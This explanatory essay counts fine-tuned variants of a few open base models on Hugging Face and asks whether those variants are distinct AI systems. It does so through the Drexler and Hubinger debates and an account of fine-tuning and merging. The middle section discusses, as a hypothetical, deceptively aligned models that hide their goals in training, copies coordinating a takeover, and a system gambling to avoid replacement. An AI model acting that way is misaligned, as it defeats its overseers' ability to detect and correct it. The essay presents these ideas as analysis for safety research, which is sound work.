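# Fine-tuned variants of a few base models and the diversity of AI systems

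## What are base models and variants, and how many of each are there?

Most publicly downloadable AI models began as copies of other models. Few organisations train a large language model from scratch because it takes so much computing power. Many more modify a model that one of those organisations has published and release the result under a new name. The company Hugging Face runs the main public repository for such models, the Hub. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models there in its spring survey.

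The language models on the Hub come mostly from a few families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked well-known open language models and the variants other people built from them. It found that 69% of the new variants in February 2026 came from Qwen, a family of models developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma together accounted for roughly 90%. One can therefore describe the Hub as two million AI systems, or as a great many versions of a few systems.

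### From base model to variant

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Small language models have a few hundred million weights, and the largest open ones have a trillion or more. To make a base model, a developer starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, is slow and very expensive. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is awkward to use as an assistant, so the developer usually goes on to post-training. This covers all the later training that gives the model its manner, skills and limits, such as practice at following instructions or rewards for answers that human raters prefer. Alibaba publishes some models at both stages, so users can download either Qwen3-0.6B-Base or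 the post-trained Qwen3-0.6B.

Outsiders can build on either one. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than its first training used. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a general model on contracts. Training an adapter is a cheaper way to get a similar effect. The developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights that work with them. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, without new training data. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and is meant to preserve its behaviour. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model.

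A model made in any of these ways is a variant (many authors write "derivative"). All the models that descend from one base model through their weights form a family. A distilled student can fall outside its teacher's family, since it may have learned from the teacher's answers without inheriting any of its weights.

People also call instances and products separate AI systems, even when they are not new variants. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a company with many customers may run thousands of instances with identical weights. A product can consist of somebody else's model plus a search function, a logo and a written prompt that sets its tone. Such a product is not a new variant, however different it feels to use, because its maker has not changed the weights.

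The Hub's "base model" field can be misleading because it lists whatever model the uploader started from, which can be a post-trained model or someone else's fine-tune. "Parent" is the clearer word for that starting model, and "child" for the model made from it.

### Family trees on the Hub

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of all 1.86 million models on the Hub in mid-2025. They used the parent field to link each declared parent to its children, and noted whether each child was a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantization or a merge. One example is the tree of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, which had 147 members. Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct children, thirteen of them quantizations and five fine-tunes. Only two, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and the tree continued through them to five generations. Some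 lineages elsewhere on the Hub run to nearly forty generations.

Long chains of fine-tuning are unusual. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links between a parent and a child, but only 40,922 chains that reached a grandchild and 10,965 that reached a great-grandchild. They left merges out of this count, so each fine-tune has one parent. About four in five fine-tunes therefore come directly from a model with no fine-tuning parent on record, and roughly one in seventeen has a great-grandparent. Family sizes are also very uneven. The links contain about 120 million pairs of siblings, or some 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tune. An average that high must come from a small number of very popular parents.

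Laufer and colleagues studied what passes from parent to child models by treating each model's metadata (the short structured record of its licence, task, languages and tags) as a stand-in for DNA. They turned each record into a list of term frequencies, giving rare terms more weight, and measured how much the lists overlapped. Models in the same tree overlapped much more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent. Random copying errors would make siblings resemble their parent more than each other, because each sibling would have its own errors and the two would differ by both sets.

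Laufer and colleagues found that individual traits tend to change in a consistent direction from parent model to variant. Licences move from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in violation of the parent's licence. Lists of supported languages shrink towards English, and documentation pages become about half as long. The licence changes on 15% of parent-variant links, and the task label on 23%.

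All of this is based on what uploaders wrote about their models. A fine-tune whose page mentions only English may handle Portuguese as well as its parent does. Some of the similarity between variants with the same parent probably comes from upload tools that fill in the same text for everyone. About 30% of variants have a page that includes the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

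Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same snapshot to study something somewhat closer to behaviour, namely whether variants gain an ability that their parents lack. He took vision as the test case. Among 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models, 50 (0.218%) were labelled for tasks that combine images and text. The rate was 0.104% for merges and 0.133% for quantizations. Quantization only rounds a model's weights, which cannot give it vision, so those cases are presumably labelling errors, and a good part of the 0.218% may be error too.

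The pattern is just as strong when fine-tunes are traced back to their parents. Of 1,063 fine-tunes with an image label, 1,005 (94.5%) had a parent with an image label. About 60% of vision models list no parent, and Cebrian interprets these as new founders whose ability then spreads within their lineages. A few parents also dominate among vision models. Three models account for 48.9% of the recorded fine-tunes from one vision model to another, and one of the three, a document reader from the Korean firm Naver, accounts for 28.2%.

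Cebrian's result fits the view that fine-tuning mostly specialises a model within a range set by its founder model, but it is weaker evidence about how many independent founders there are. He acknowledges that uploaders often leave the parent field empty, and many vision models reuse the weights of a text model. The second most prolific parent on his list, llava-v1.6-mistral-7b, was built this way from a text model by the French company Mistral. If the builder of such a model declares no parent, the data show a new family where there is only a branch of an old one. His labels are noisy in the other direction too, since about a third of the fine-tunes of vision models have no image label, and it is hard to believe that so many of them lost the ability to process images.

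### How many variants each base has

Hugging Face published newer counts in August 2026. According to the passage that the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes, Qwen had 151,448 variants on the Hub, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models together and 4.7 times as many as Llama. Qwen gained 180 to 210 variants a day through the first seven months of the year. The table lists these totals beside the shares of new variants in *The ATOM Report*.

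| Developer | Constellation Research: variants on the Hub, August 2026 | Lambert and Brand: share of new variants, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151,448 (Qwen) | 69% (Qwen) |
| Google | 82,506 | about 10% (Gemma) |
| Meta | about 58,000, including about 32,000 from Llama | 11% (Llama) |
| DeepSeek | – | about 1%, together with all other Chinese developers except Alibaba |

The figures for Meta are calculated from the ratios in the quotation. The DeepSeek entry comes from subtracting Qwen's 69% of new variants from the 70% for all Chinese developers. The two columns also cover different sets of models. Lambert and Brand track only generative language models, while the August totals for Google and Meta presumably include older models for classifying text and images, which people have been fine-tuning for years.

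Qwen's lead is recent. In January 2024 it had 1% of new variants, while European models, in practice Mistral's, had 58%. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, and the European share had fallen to 4% by February 2026. The most popular base has thus changed twice in about two years, but developers have continued to favour one base at a time. Although many new developers released open models in 2025, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found fine-tuned models concentrating on five organisations (Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek).

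Qwen is a brand that covers several base models. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 open models under the name (Fortune, 2026), and Lambert and Brand count 66 in the Qwen3 generation alone. Some of these are post-trained versions of others, and some are separate base models of different sizes. Laufer and colleagues treat each size as the root of its own family, so they count the 0.5-billion-weight and 1.8-billion-weight Qwen1.5 models as unrelated. This is correct if being related means sharing weights, but it probably understates how alike the models are, since one company built both and had every reason to reuse its data and methods. Counting by brand overstates how alike they are, because it groups models that share no weights.

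Base models are harder to count than variants. Lambert and Brand's list of every prominent open language model since ChatGPT has about 1,500 entries, but it mixes base models with their developers' own post-trained versions. So there must be well under 1,500 base models that people build on heavily, and they come from only a few developers.

The number of Qwen variants also depends on who is counting. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448, while Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in its statement to Fortune. Lambert and Brand count a variant only if it has had more than five downloads in its lifetime, and they exclude files that merely convert a model to a format for home computers. Even with these filters, they think a jump in their data for June 2024 is mostly spam.

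All these totals depend on what uploaders declare about their own models. Fewer than 200,000 of the 1.86 million models in the 2025 snapshot declare a fine-tuning parent. The rest are adapters, quantizations, merges, original models, and an unknown number of variants whose uploaders left the field blank. Declared links are also imprecise. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Hub's "finetune" label covers full fine-tuning, distillation and training on human feedback, though it still treats declared parentage as the most reliable ground truth available. Intermediaries can also obscure which base model a variant comes from. Unsloth, the third-largest source of variants in the August count after Alibaba and Google, is a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantized or ready-to-tune form. Many of the models that name Unsloth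 as their parent are ultimately derived from Qwen models.

The totals leave out variants with no recorded parent model, but they include duplicates and spam. Nobody has measured how far these two errors cancel out. The ranking looks more reliable than the absolute numbers, because Qwen comes first on every count.

### Uploads and use

An upload that nobody runs hardly adds to the diversity of AI systems. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on which uploads people download, drawn from the Hugging Face Hub's logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The study counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That excluded more than half of the Hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of downloads. About half of all downloads (49.6%) went to the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in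 at least one of 265 weeks. Hugging Face's spring survey gives the same share for the top 200 models overall, which looks like a mistake. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, 1.5% of repositories now account for 99.2% of downloads.

A census weighted by downloads therefore effectively covers a few thousand models, or perhaps tens of thousands. It also ranks developers differently. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of any account, at 16.4%. It repackages other developers' models, mainly by quantizing them, and does not train base models. It and two similar accounts had over 22% of recent downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen under their own names. Longpre and colleagues also had people annotate the most downloaded models. In that sample, quantized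 models accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, models made with adapters or similar lightweight methods for 8.8%, and merged models for 1.3%. Much of the demand for variants is therefore for original models in a more convenient format.

Longpre and colleagues credited each download of a variant to the developer of its base model. Google, Meta and OpenAI together held between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. Even by this measure, the share of developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than 50%. Much of this is because the data cover every kind of model. When the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of hobbyists began to publish artistic styles for it, and unaffiliated users and online communities gained share from then on. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, with DeepSeek and Qwen together accounting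 for 14% of recent downloads. The claim that a few base models dominate therefore holds best for language models, and much less well for the Hub as a whole.

Downloads are a rough measure of use, and the errors are large. The popular serving program vLLM downloads an old model called OPT-125M every time its automatic tests run. To exclude such traffic, Longpre and colleagues often count a download only if the model is less than a year old. Downloads can also understate use because, as Lambert and Brand point out, a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and run it for many customers. Models with under a billion weights have had 83% of all downloads, according to The AI Wire's summary, but these are not the systems people mean when they discuss advanced AI. Developers' own claims also need care. Fortune gives Alibaba's models more than three billion downloads within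 six months, while Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million for Qwen from November 2023 to March 2026.

The amount of text processed is a better measure where the data exist. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models, publishes how much text each of its most-used open models handles. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1% of that traffic and Xiaomi 27.2%, while Meta, which had led with 37.4% a year earlier, no longer appeared among the top ten models. DeepSeek's models are therefore heavily used but have few recorded variants, at least among those Lambert and Brand accept. A plausible reason is that DeepSeek's main models have hundreds of billions of weights, which makes them expensive to fine-tune, whereas Qwen comes in many sizes that fit on one machine. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter as a general measure because its users and its selection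 of models are unusual, so the exact shares are not very reliable. But the gap between DeepSeek's traffic and its share of new variants is too wide to be explained by OpenRouter's unusual users and models.

The largest gap in the count is closed models, whose developers sell access but don't release the weights. Earlier work cited by Longpre and colleagues attributes 80% of usage and 95% of revenue to closed models. Some of their developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers. Each fine-tune is a variant with its own weights or adapter, but it has no public page or parent field, and nobody outside the company can tell how many there are.

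## Why does it matter whether variants count as distinct systems?

Many forecasts about advanced AI depend on how many independent systems there will be. If there are many, then when one has a fault, the others can take over its work, notice the fault, or resist the system if it becomes dangerous. If the systems are near-copies, they may all share the fault. The fault that worries AI safety researchers most is misalignment, which means that a system pursues something other than what its developers and users want.

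### Drexler's forecast of many services

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known forecast that AI would consist of many systems in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Earlier writing on AI risk had mostly imagined one artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, pursuing an open-ended goal. Drexler expected developers to first build AI services that each do a bounded task, such as translating documents, with limited time and computing power. Together, the services could outperform people across a wide range of work, although none of them would be a general agent. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. In it, "general intelligence" refers to the whole collection of services.

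Readers have found two safety benefits in the AI services model. People can supervise each sector of the economy separately, and hand over more work as they come to understand the systems in it. A rogue general AI would also find few easy gains in an economy already full of capable services. Both benefits depend on the services actually being separate. If they all run on the same weights and those weights are misaligned, the services that should have competed with the rogue model are already running on it.

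Many readers took Drexler to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, so automation would spread gradually from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. He may not have meant this. When he published, fine-tuning had only recently become popular for language models, and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2. Someone who discussed the model with him recalls that he could easily imagine all the services being housed on one floor of the offices of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. So his forecast of many services is compatible with a single owner. According to *how and why to read drexler on ai*, in his later work he still argues against putting agents at the centre of the picture but says little about how economic concentration will develop.

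### The cost of starting from scratch

Training a separate model for every task makes sense when training is cheap. It is very wasteful when adequate performance takes something like 10^25 arithmetic operations. A sympathetic critic of Drexler illustrated this in 2023 with invented figures. Suppose that it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Now suppose instead that a developer can build a general model for $999 billion and adapt it to any task for another $1 billion. The first task costs the same either way, but the second costs $1 trillion under one plan and $1 billion under the other. For *n* tasks, the totals in billions of dollars are:

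- separate models: 1,000 × *n*
- one shared model: 999 + *n*

With a thousand tasks, that is $1,000 trillion against about $2 trillion.

The critic concluded that automation could go from almost no tasks to almost all of them rather quickly, since most of the cost comes before the first task. The critic also concluded that only a few firms could afford to make the general models, and that a firm whose model had a hundredth of the leader's training compute would have practically no market. Most important AI systems would therefore be modified versions of a few base models, and a problem in one base could carry over to variants throughout the economy. The critic thought that concentration might roughly offset this danger, because a few firms are easier to control than many.

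Some specialisation would remain, because general models are expensive to run. A company that only needs translation has good reason to adapt a large model and then compress it as far as the task allows. A company that wants an AI chief executive might keep as much generality as it can. Quantized models are popular on the Hub, which is consistent with this. Very small models are also popular there, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that firms far behind the leader would have no market.

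The example is better evidence about cost than about diversity. It assumes that adaptation accounts for 0.1% of the cost of the first automated task, and a small share seems right, since fine-tuning is usually far cheaper than pretraining. But a cheap change can still be important. Changing the lock on a door costs very little compared with building the house, yet it determines who can get in. Judging how important a change fine-tuning makes requires looking at the system's behaviour, not at the cost of the change.

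### Hubinger's case for similar systems

Evan Hubinger had made a broader argument in 2020, while working at MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. He expected the first AGI systems to probably be very similar to each other. He used the term "homogeneity" for how alike the deployed AI systems are. He cared most about homogeneity in alignment, or whether all the systems would be aligned to about the same degree or aligned and misaligned systems would exist side by side.

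Hubinger gave five reasons to expect AI systems to be similar, beginning with cost. Training the first advanced system should take far more computing power than running it, so its developer will be able to run many copies and will fine-tune them for new uses instead of training again. He expected this even in a world of AI services like the one Drexler described. For most other organisations, buying or licensing the system will also be much cheaper than training a competing one.

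Some will compete anyway, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another state's AI for its security. Hubinger expected such competitors to copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. He also expected developers to use the first advanced systems to help build later ones. If those systems are reasonably good at alignment work, their successors should end up with similar alignment, especially if they are fine-tuned from the earlier systems. Smaller and more reckless organisations will eventually be able to afford a system as good as the first one, but he thought the leading systems would be so far ahead by then that the newcomers' systems wouldn't be capable enough to threaten human survival.

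Copying and licensing produce systems with the same weights, whereas imitation produces systems that share a method and perhaps some data. The concentration of variants on the Hub is good evidence of shared weights. It is weaker evidence that similarity persists over time, because the most popular base for open language models has passed from Mistral to Meta to Alibaba, and each of these companies trains its own models.

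The history of technology offers some evidence of imitation. Opposing sides flew very similar fighter aircraft in both world wars, nearly all of them slow, cloth-covered biplanes in the First and metal monoplanes in the Second. But the degree of similarity depends on what is compared, since vehicles in general vary much more than fighters do. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample to the idea that high stakes favour copying. Its scientists developed two quite different atomic bombs at the same time because they weren't sure which would work, and the United States used both. An organisation that fears an expensive failure may likewise try two designs.

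Large models may also grow alike without anyone copying. A standard result in statistics splits a model's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Variance measures how far the predictions of separately trained models scatter around their average. In experiments from around 2020, variance first rose as researchers made neural networks larger, then fell once the networks were big enough to fit their training data exactly. Lower variance means that separately trained models give more similar answers. That would make unrelated models less independent than they look, so a population of separately trained systems would differ less from a population of variants. It is much harder to draw conclusions about alignment, because the experiments measured predictions on test data, and nobody has shown how small the remaining variance must be before two models have the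 same goals.

### Many actors, similar systems

People often run together the number of actors and the diversity of their systems. A world is multipolar if power rests with several independent actors, and unipolar if it rests with one. Hubinger pointed out that the arrival of advanced AI could be slow, gradual and multipolar, with many organisations using AI, and still be homogeneous because all their systems are basically the same. He thought this quite plausible. Either number of actors can go with either degree of similarity:

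| | Similar systems | Dissimilar systems |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | One developer runs many copies of one model | One developer builds many unlike models |
| Several actors | Many organisations license or fine-tune the same base model | Each organisation trains its own model in its own way |

The existence of many services or many companies doesn't imply that the future lies in the bottom right-hand cell, although Drexler's forecast is sometimes used as if it placed the future there. If the variants in the bottom left-hand cell behave alike in some dangerous way, a world with many competing firms could still have a single point of failure.

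Hubinger saw four consequences of homogeneity in alignment, and critics contested all of them. One is that either nearly all advanced systems will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. People with aligned AIs would then be unlikely to lose to a coalition of misaligned ones, because the two groups would not exist together. A critic objected that a second developer might save money by skipping the alignment work if the system performed its everyday tasks well enough without it. Hubinger replied that any developer will want an aligned system, and that copying the existing method is the most cautious way to get one. This seems right for developers who are trying to be cautious, but it doesn't cover people who fine-tune a model to remove its limits.

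Hubinger also expected similar AIs to cooperate easily, particularly if they share nearly all their weights. This would make disasters caused by AIs failing to coordinate or reach a bargain unlikely. His main critic objected that humans are also built very much alike and still go to war. Even identical systems can conflict if they have indexical preferences, which are preferences about themselves or their own situation. For example, two copies might each want to control the same computer. Hubinger accepted that AIs working for different people would have some such preferences, but he thought bargaining between these AIs would be much less dangerous than bargaining between people and a misaligned AI.

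Similarity could make bargaining more dangerous in another way. Two systems with the same design may find it easier to check whether the other will keep a promise or carry out a threat, and threats could be more attractive when the other side can check them. Owners may also fine-tune their variants to represent them in negotiations, and the variants may then disagree about what a fair bargain is.

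The longest dispute was over warning shots, incidents that reveal a danger before it becomes irreversible. Hubinger was concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. He argued that if a deceptive model gets through training unnoticed, its many copies can wait, giving no early warning, and then act together when people can't recover. Similar goals would also let the systems pool their resources, so each could be less capable than a lone system would need to be.

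Hubinger's main critic listed several ways a warning might still come. An incompetent system could try to deceive people and get caught. A system facing replacement could take a desperate gamble. Researchers could demonstrate the deception convincingly, or another AI could expose it. On this account, homogeneity clearly removes only the last possibility. Hubinger answered that a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle, and that a system has less reason to gamble if its replacement will have the same goals. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a warning shot, since the critic included a discovery in the laboratory and Hubinger wanted one to involve real harm. The critic's list makes the claim that no warning will come look too strong, but Hubinger's point about replacement does apply to close variants, because a model loses less when its successor inherits its goals.

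The last consequence is that the alignment of the first advanced system becomes critical, because later systems will tend to share it. Developers couldn't count on feedback after deployment to correct their mistakes. The critic replied that if feedback works, alignment will change over time and the systems won't stay homogeneous. Hubinger thought that many organisations would keep copying a method even after someone had shown that it had safety problems.

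### Alike in what respect?

The most important objection to Hubinger came from his main critic, who argued that systems can be alike in one respect and different in another, so anyone who calls them "homogeneous" should specify the respect. As the critic read him, Hubinger's points about cost and imitation show only that systems will share algorithms, and he then assumes that systems with the same algorithms will have the same alignment. The critic rejected this assumption because organisations fine-tune on very different data for different tasks, as they were already doing with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and alignment may depend heavily on that data.

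The critic still expected most systems to have similar alignment, but because people will put effort into aligning them, not because they share a base model. The difference matters because the base model is what needs checking if alignment comes with it, whereas alignment that comes from later effort can fail in any variant whose developer doesn't make that effort.

Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters less once a model is general enough to do all the tasks its users need. Fine-tuning such a model, or writing a clever prompt, mostly specifies which task it should do, which he called "task location". For example, further training on contracts makes a general model draft them more reliably. But this training gives it little reason to change its goal, whether it was really trying to do what its users asked or pursuing a hidden goal. The training that made the model general therefore fixes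 its alignment, and its variants share that training.

This answer depends on what sort of thing a large model is. Hubinger had in mind a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a fairly coherent goal. He said he felt pretty uncertain whether advanced models would be like that, and his critic doubted it. If a model has one stable goal, the goal could plausibly survive a little extra training. If its behaviour instead comes from many habits, fine-tuning might strengthen some and weaken others, and variants could end up with quite different dispositions. Another participant in the debate leaned towards the second view and described the likely outcome as the same learning algorithms with different trained models.

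Even if models have coherent goals, different models might have different ones. Hubinger thought misaligned systems would usually share their goals, because copies have the same goals, fine-tuning mostly preserves existing goals, and a misaligned system could pass its goals on to the systems it helps to build. If developers trained a new model from scratch with a similar process, he expected that process to favour the same simple substitutes for what they wanted. Others expected such failures to produce more or less random goals. This disagreement matters much more for separately trained models than for variants of one base model, which all start from the same pretrained model. Whether the variants share goals depends almost entirely on how much the later training changes.

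### Millions of AIs or a handful?

The same disagreement came up again in 2023, over Drexler's record as a forecaster. The critic with the trillion-dollar example credited him with one correct prediction, that there would be millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit. An opponent replied that there were only a handful in the sense that matters. There were many copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, but the opponent said nobody had ever doubted that AIs would be copied.

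The opponent argued that copies of GPT-4 lack the differences that make people separate agents. They have the same values, apart from whatever the prompt adds, and the same memories, since an upgrade reaches all of them, and they have no factions. Three large laboratories had also built three large general models, and AI had not become a market in small components that businesses combine as they like. If such a model tried to seize power, its copies would have no obvious reason to fight each other.

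Drexler's defender replied that, importantly, prompts already vary a model's values. GPT-4 was also being sold as a bounded service, much as Drexler had described, and was not making long-term plans with its copies. Nobody had yet seen groups of GPT-4 copies coordinate, so the claim that they would act as one was speculation. General ability also doesn't rule out a division of labour, since human workers are highly general and still specialise.

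The opponent saw the service model as a business decision and thought companies were already moving towards agents. The opponent also expected a model's goals to lie more in its weights and less in its prompts, partly because developers were trying to train them in. The opponent has the stronger argument about values, at least for instances that share weights and differ only in a short prompt. The claim about memories is weaker. Copies share what they learned in training, but two instances working for rival companies see different documents and receive different instructions. They may have the same values but different knowledge, which alone could make it hard for them to act together.

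The opponent then conceded that a world with millions of different fine-tunes of the biggest language models, owned by different companies, would be somewhat similar to Drexler's forecast. The opponent didn't expect such a world, but acknowledged that something like it was happening with smaller models such as Llama.

For small open models, the variants on the Hub already meet a good part of this condition. It is unclear whether this is true of the biggest models, which have few publicly recorded variants. The concession also favors Drexler's side, because it counts fine-tuned models with separate owners as separate systems, even though on Hubinger's view fine-tuning could leave their alignment almost unchanged.

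### Claims that evidence can test

None of the participants had much evidence about variants when they wrote, but researchers can check some of their claims on existing models, without waiting for AGI.

If Hubinger is right that fine-tuning mostly locates a task, variants of the same base model should share traits, because a disposition present in the base model should remain after developers train it for unrelated work. Experimenters can test this by planting a trait in a model, fine-tuning it in different ways, and checking whether the trait survives. Evidence that ordinary fine-tuning regularly removes such traits or replaces them with new ones would count against his argument.

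The worry about one flaw spreading through the economy depends on variants of one base model failing on the same inputs more often than unrelated models do. The comparison with unrelated models is necessary because two good models will both get the hardest questions wrong, and separately trained models may have become similar for other reasons. If unrelated models fail on the same inputs almost as often as variants do, replacing variants with separately trained systems would add little diversity.

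Whether related models coordinate easily needs its own test, since two models can give the same answers and still fail to cooperate when their instructions conflict. A useful experiment would give related models opposing goals or different private information, and compare them with unrelated models in the same position. It should also test identical copies separately from fine-tuned variants, since the two tend to be treated alike in the argument about shared weights.

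Critics of the homogeneity argument expect fine-tuning on different data to produce different alignment, even in variants of the same base model. For that to be true, the variants would have to differ in what they refuse, whom they obey, or what they do when unmonitored, not just in tone or subject.

Variants with different owners could count as distinct systems even if all of this training left them alike. If a developer finds and runs every use of its model itself, it remains one actor, however many services it sells. If outside businesses build on the model, each may have its own customers, instructions and confidential information, and may be able to switch off its own variant. Whether that makes the businesses independent depends on what the base model's developer can still change or withdraw.

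## What do fine-tuning, merging and distillation change in a model?

Hubinger and his main critic disagreed about how much later training changes a model. When a base model and its variant are both public, anyone can check part of this by comparing their weights. The comparison shows which weights differ and by how much, but measuring the effect on behaviour requires separate tests.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

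A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. However many steps fine-tuning takes, the result for each matrix is the old matrix plus a difference:

new *W* = old *W* + Δ*W*

In full fine-tuning, every entry of Δ*W* can take any value. For a single matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with seven or eight billion weights, training can adjust about 16.8 million numbers.

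Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to train an adapter, builds the difference from two thin matrices:

Δ*W* = *B* × *A*

*B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. The developer chooses *r*, called the rank. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* have 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as in the full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that LoRA adapters are less than 1% of a model's weights.

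Multiplying *B* by *A* still produces a full 4,096 by 4,096 table, and adding it to *W* changes nearly every entry. LoRA restricts the pattern of the change, because every row of Δ*W* must be a mixture of the same 16 rows. This restriction is often mild in practice. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that rank-one adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. A rank-one adapter for the matrix above has 8,192 numbers.

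### How many weights post-training alters

Developers do most post-training in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example answers and train it to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often score answers by checking whether they are right.

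*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left about 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its base model's weights even after more than 8,000 steps of RL.

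The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices, and the differences had almost full rank. An RL update is small because it changes fewer entries, with hardly any constraint on the pattern of changes. A LoRA update changes nearly every entry, but it is small because the changes must follow a tightly constrained pattern.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Each repeat produced almost the same model as the first run, with 94% of weights identical in one case and 90.5% in the other. The repeats scored slightly higher on average, so being able to update the other weights seems to have made little difference.

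These percentages depend on what counts as a change. Most models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, and rounding can erase smaller changes. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This rule misses some real changes in very small weights, such as a single step of about 0.000008 in a weight near 0.001.

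Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the fixed tolerance, and the two studies' results differ widely for some of the same models. The first row of the table compares a small Qwen model with a version DeepSeek fine-tuned. The other rows compare that version with models other developers made from it.

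| Resulting model | Training | Unchanged, Zhu and colleagues | Unchanged, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| MiniMath | Supervised, mathematics | – | 60.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL, mathematics | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | RL, code | 45.5% | 70.3% |
| ProRL | Long RL, mixed tasks | 38.4% | – |
| ProRL-v2 | Long RL, mixed tasks | 36.3% | – |

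RL usually changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but the ranges overlap. MiniMath left more of its weights unchanged than one of the RL models on Wu and colleagues' list, which left 46.5% unchanged. Longer RL runs also change more weights than shorter ones. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each training step larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Many of the "unchanged" weights are therefore ones whose updates were too small to survive rounding.

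The base model also partly determines which weights later training changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they calculated what share of the weights changed by at least one run had been changed by both. In the layer they report, this share was 55% to 60% depending on the matrix, modestly above the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

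### Task vectors and merging

Subtracting a base model's weights from a variant's gives a list of differences called a task vector. If θ stands for all the weights of a model, then:

task vector δ = θ(variant) − θ(base)

Adding δ back to the base recreates the variant, and adding half of it gives a model partway between the two. Subtracting δ from the base can make the model worse at the task. To merge several variants of the same base, a developer adds up their task vectors, scales the total by some number α, and adds it to the base:

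θ(merged) = θ(base) + α(δ₁ + δ₂ + …)

With two variants and α = ½, this is the plain average of their weights. Popular refinements drop the smaller differences, resolve conflicts where one variant raised a weight and another lowered it, or delete differences at random and enlarge the rest.

It's surprising that averaging works at all, because it usually fails for models trained separately. A network with two internal units shows why. Suppose it computes the size of a number *x*, ignoring its sign. One unit outputs *x* when *x* is positive, the other outputs −*x* when *x* is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. The weights going into the units are 1 and −1, and the weights coming out are both 1.

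A second network with incoming weights of −1 and 1 computes the same thing as the first, whose weights are 1 and −1, because it has the same units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks makes both incoming weights 0, so the result outputs 0 for every input. Swapping the second network's units before averaging makes the order match, and the average then computes the same thing as the original networks.

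A layer with *n* units has *n*! equivalent orderings, and nothing makes training runs that start from different random weights arrive at the same one. Aligning the units before merging can help, but it doesn't guarantee a good merge because separately trained models also differ in other ways. Simple averaging isn't defined for models with different numbers of layers or units. Variants of one base model mostly avoid these problems because they inherit the same ordering of units, and ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes the weights enough to disrupt it.

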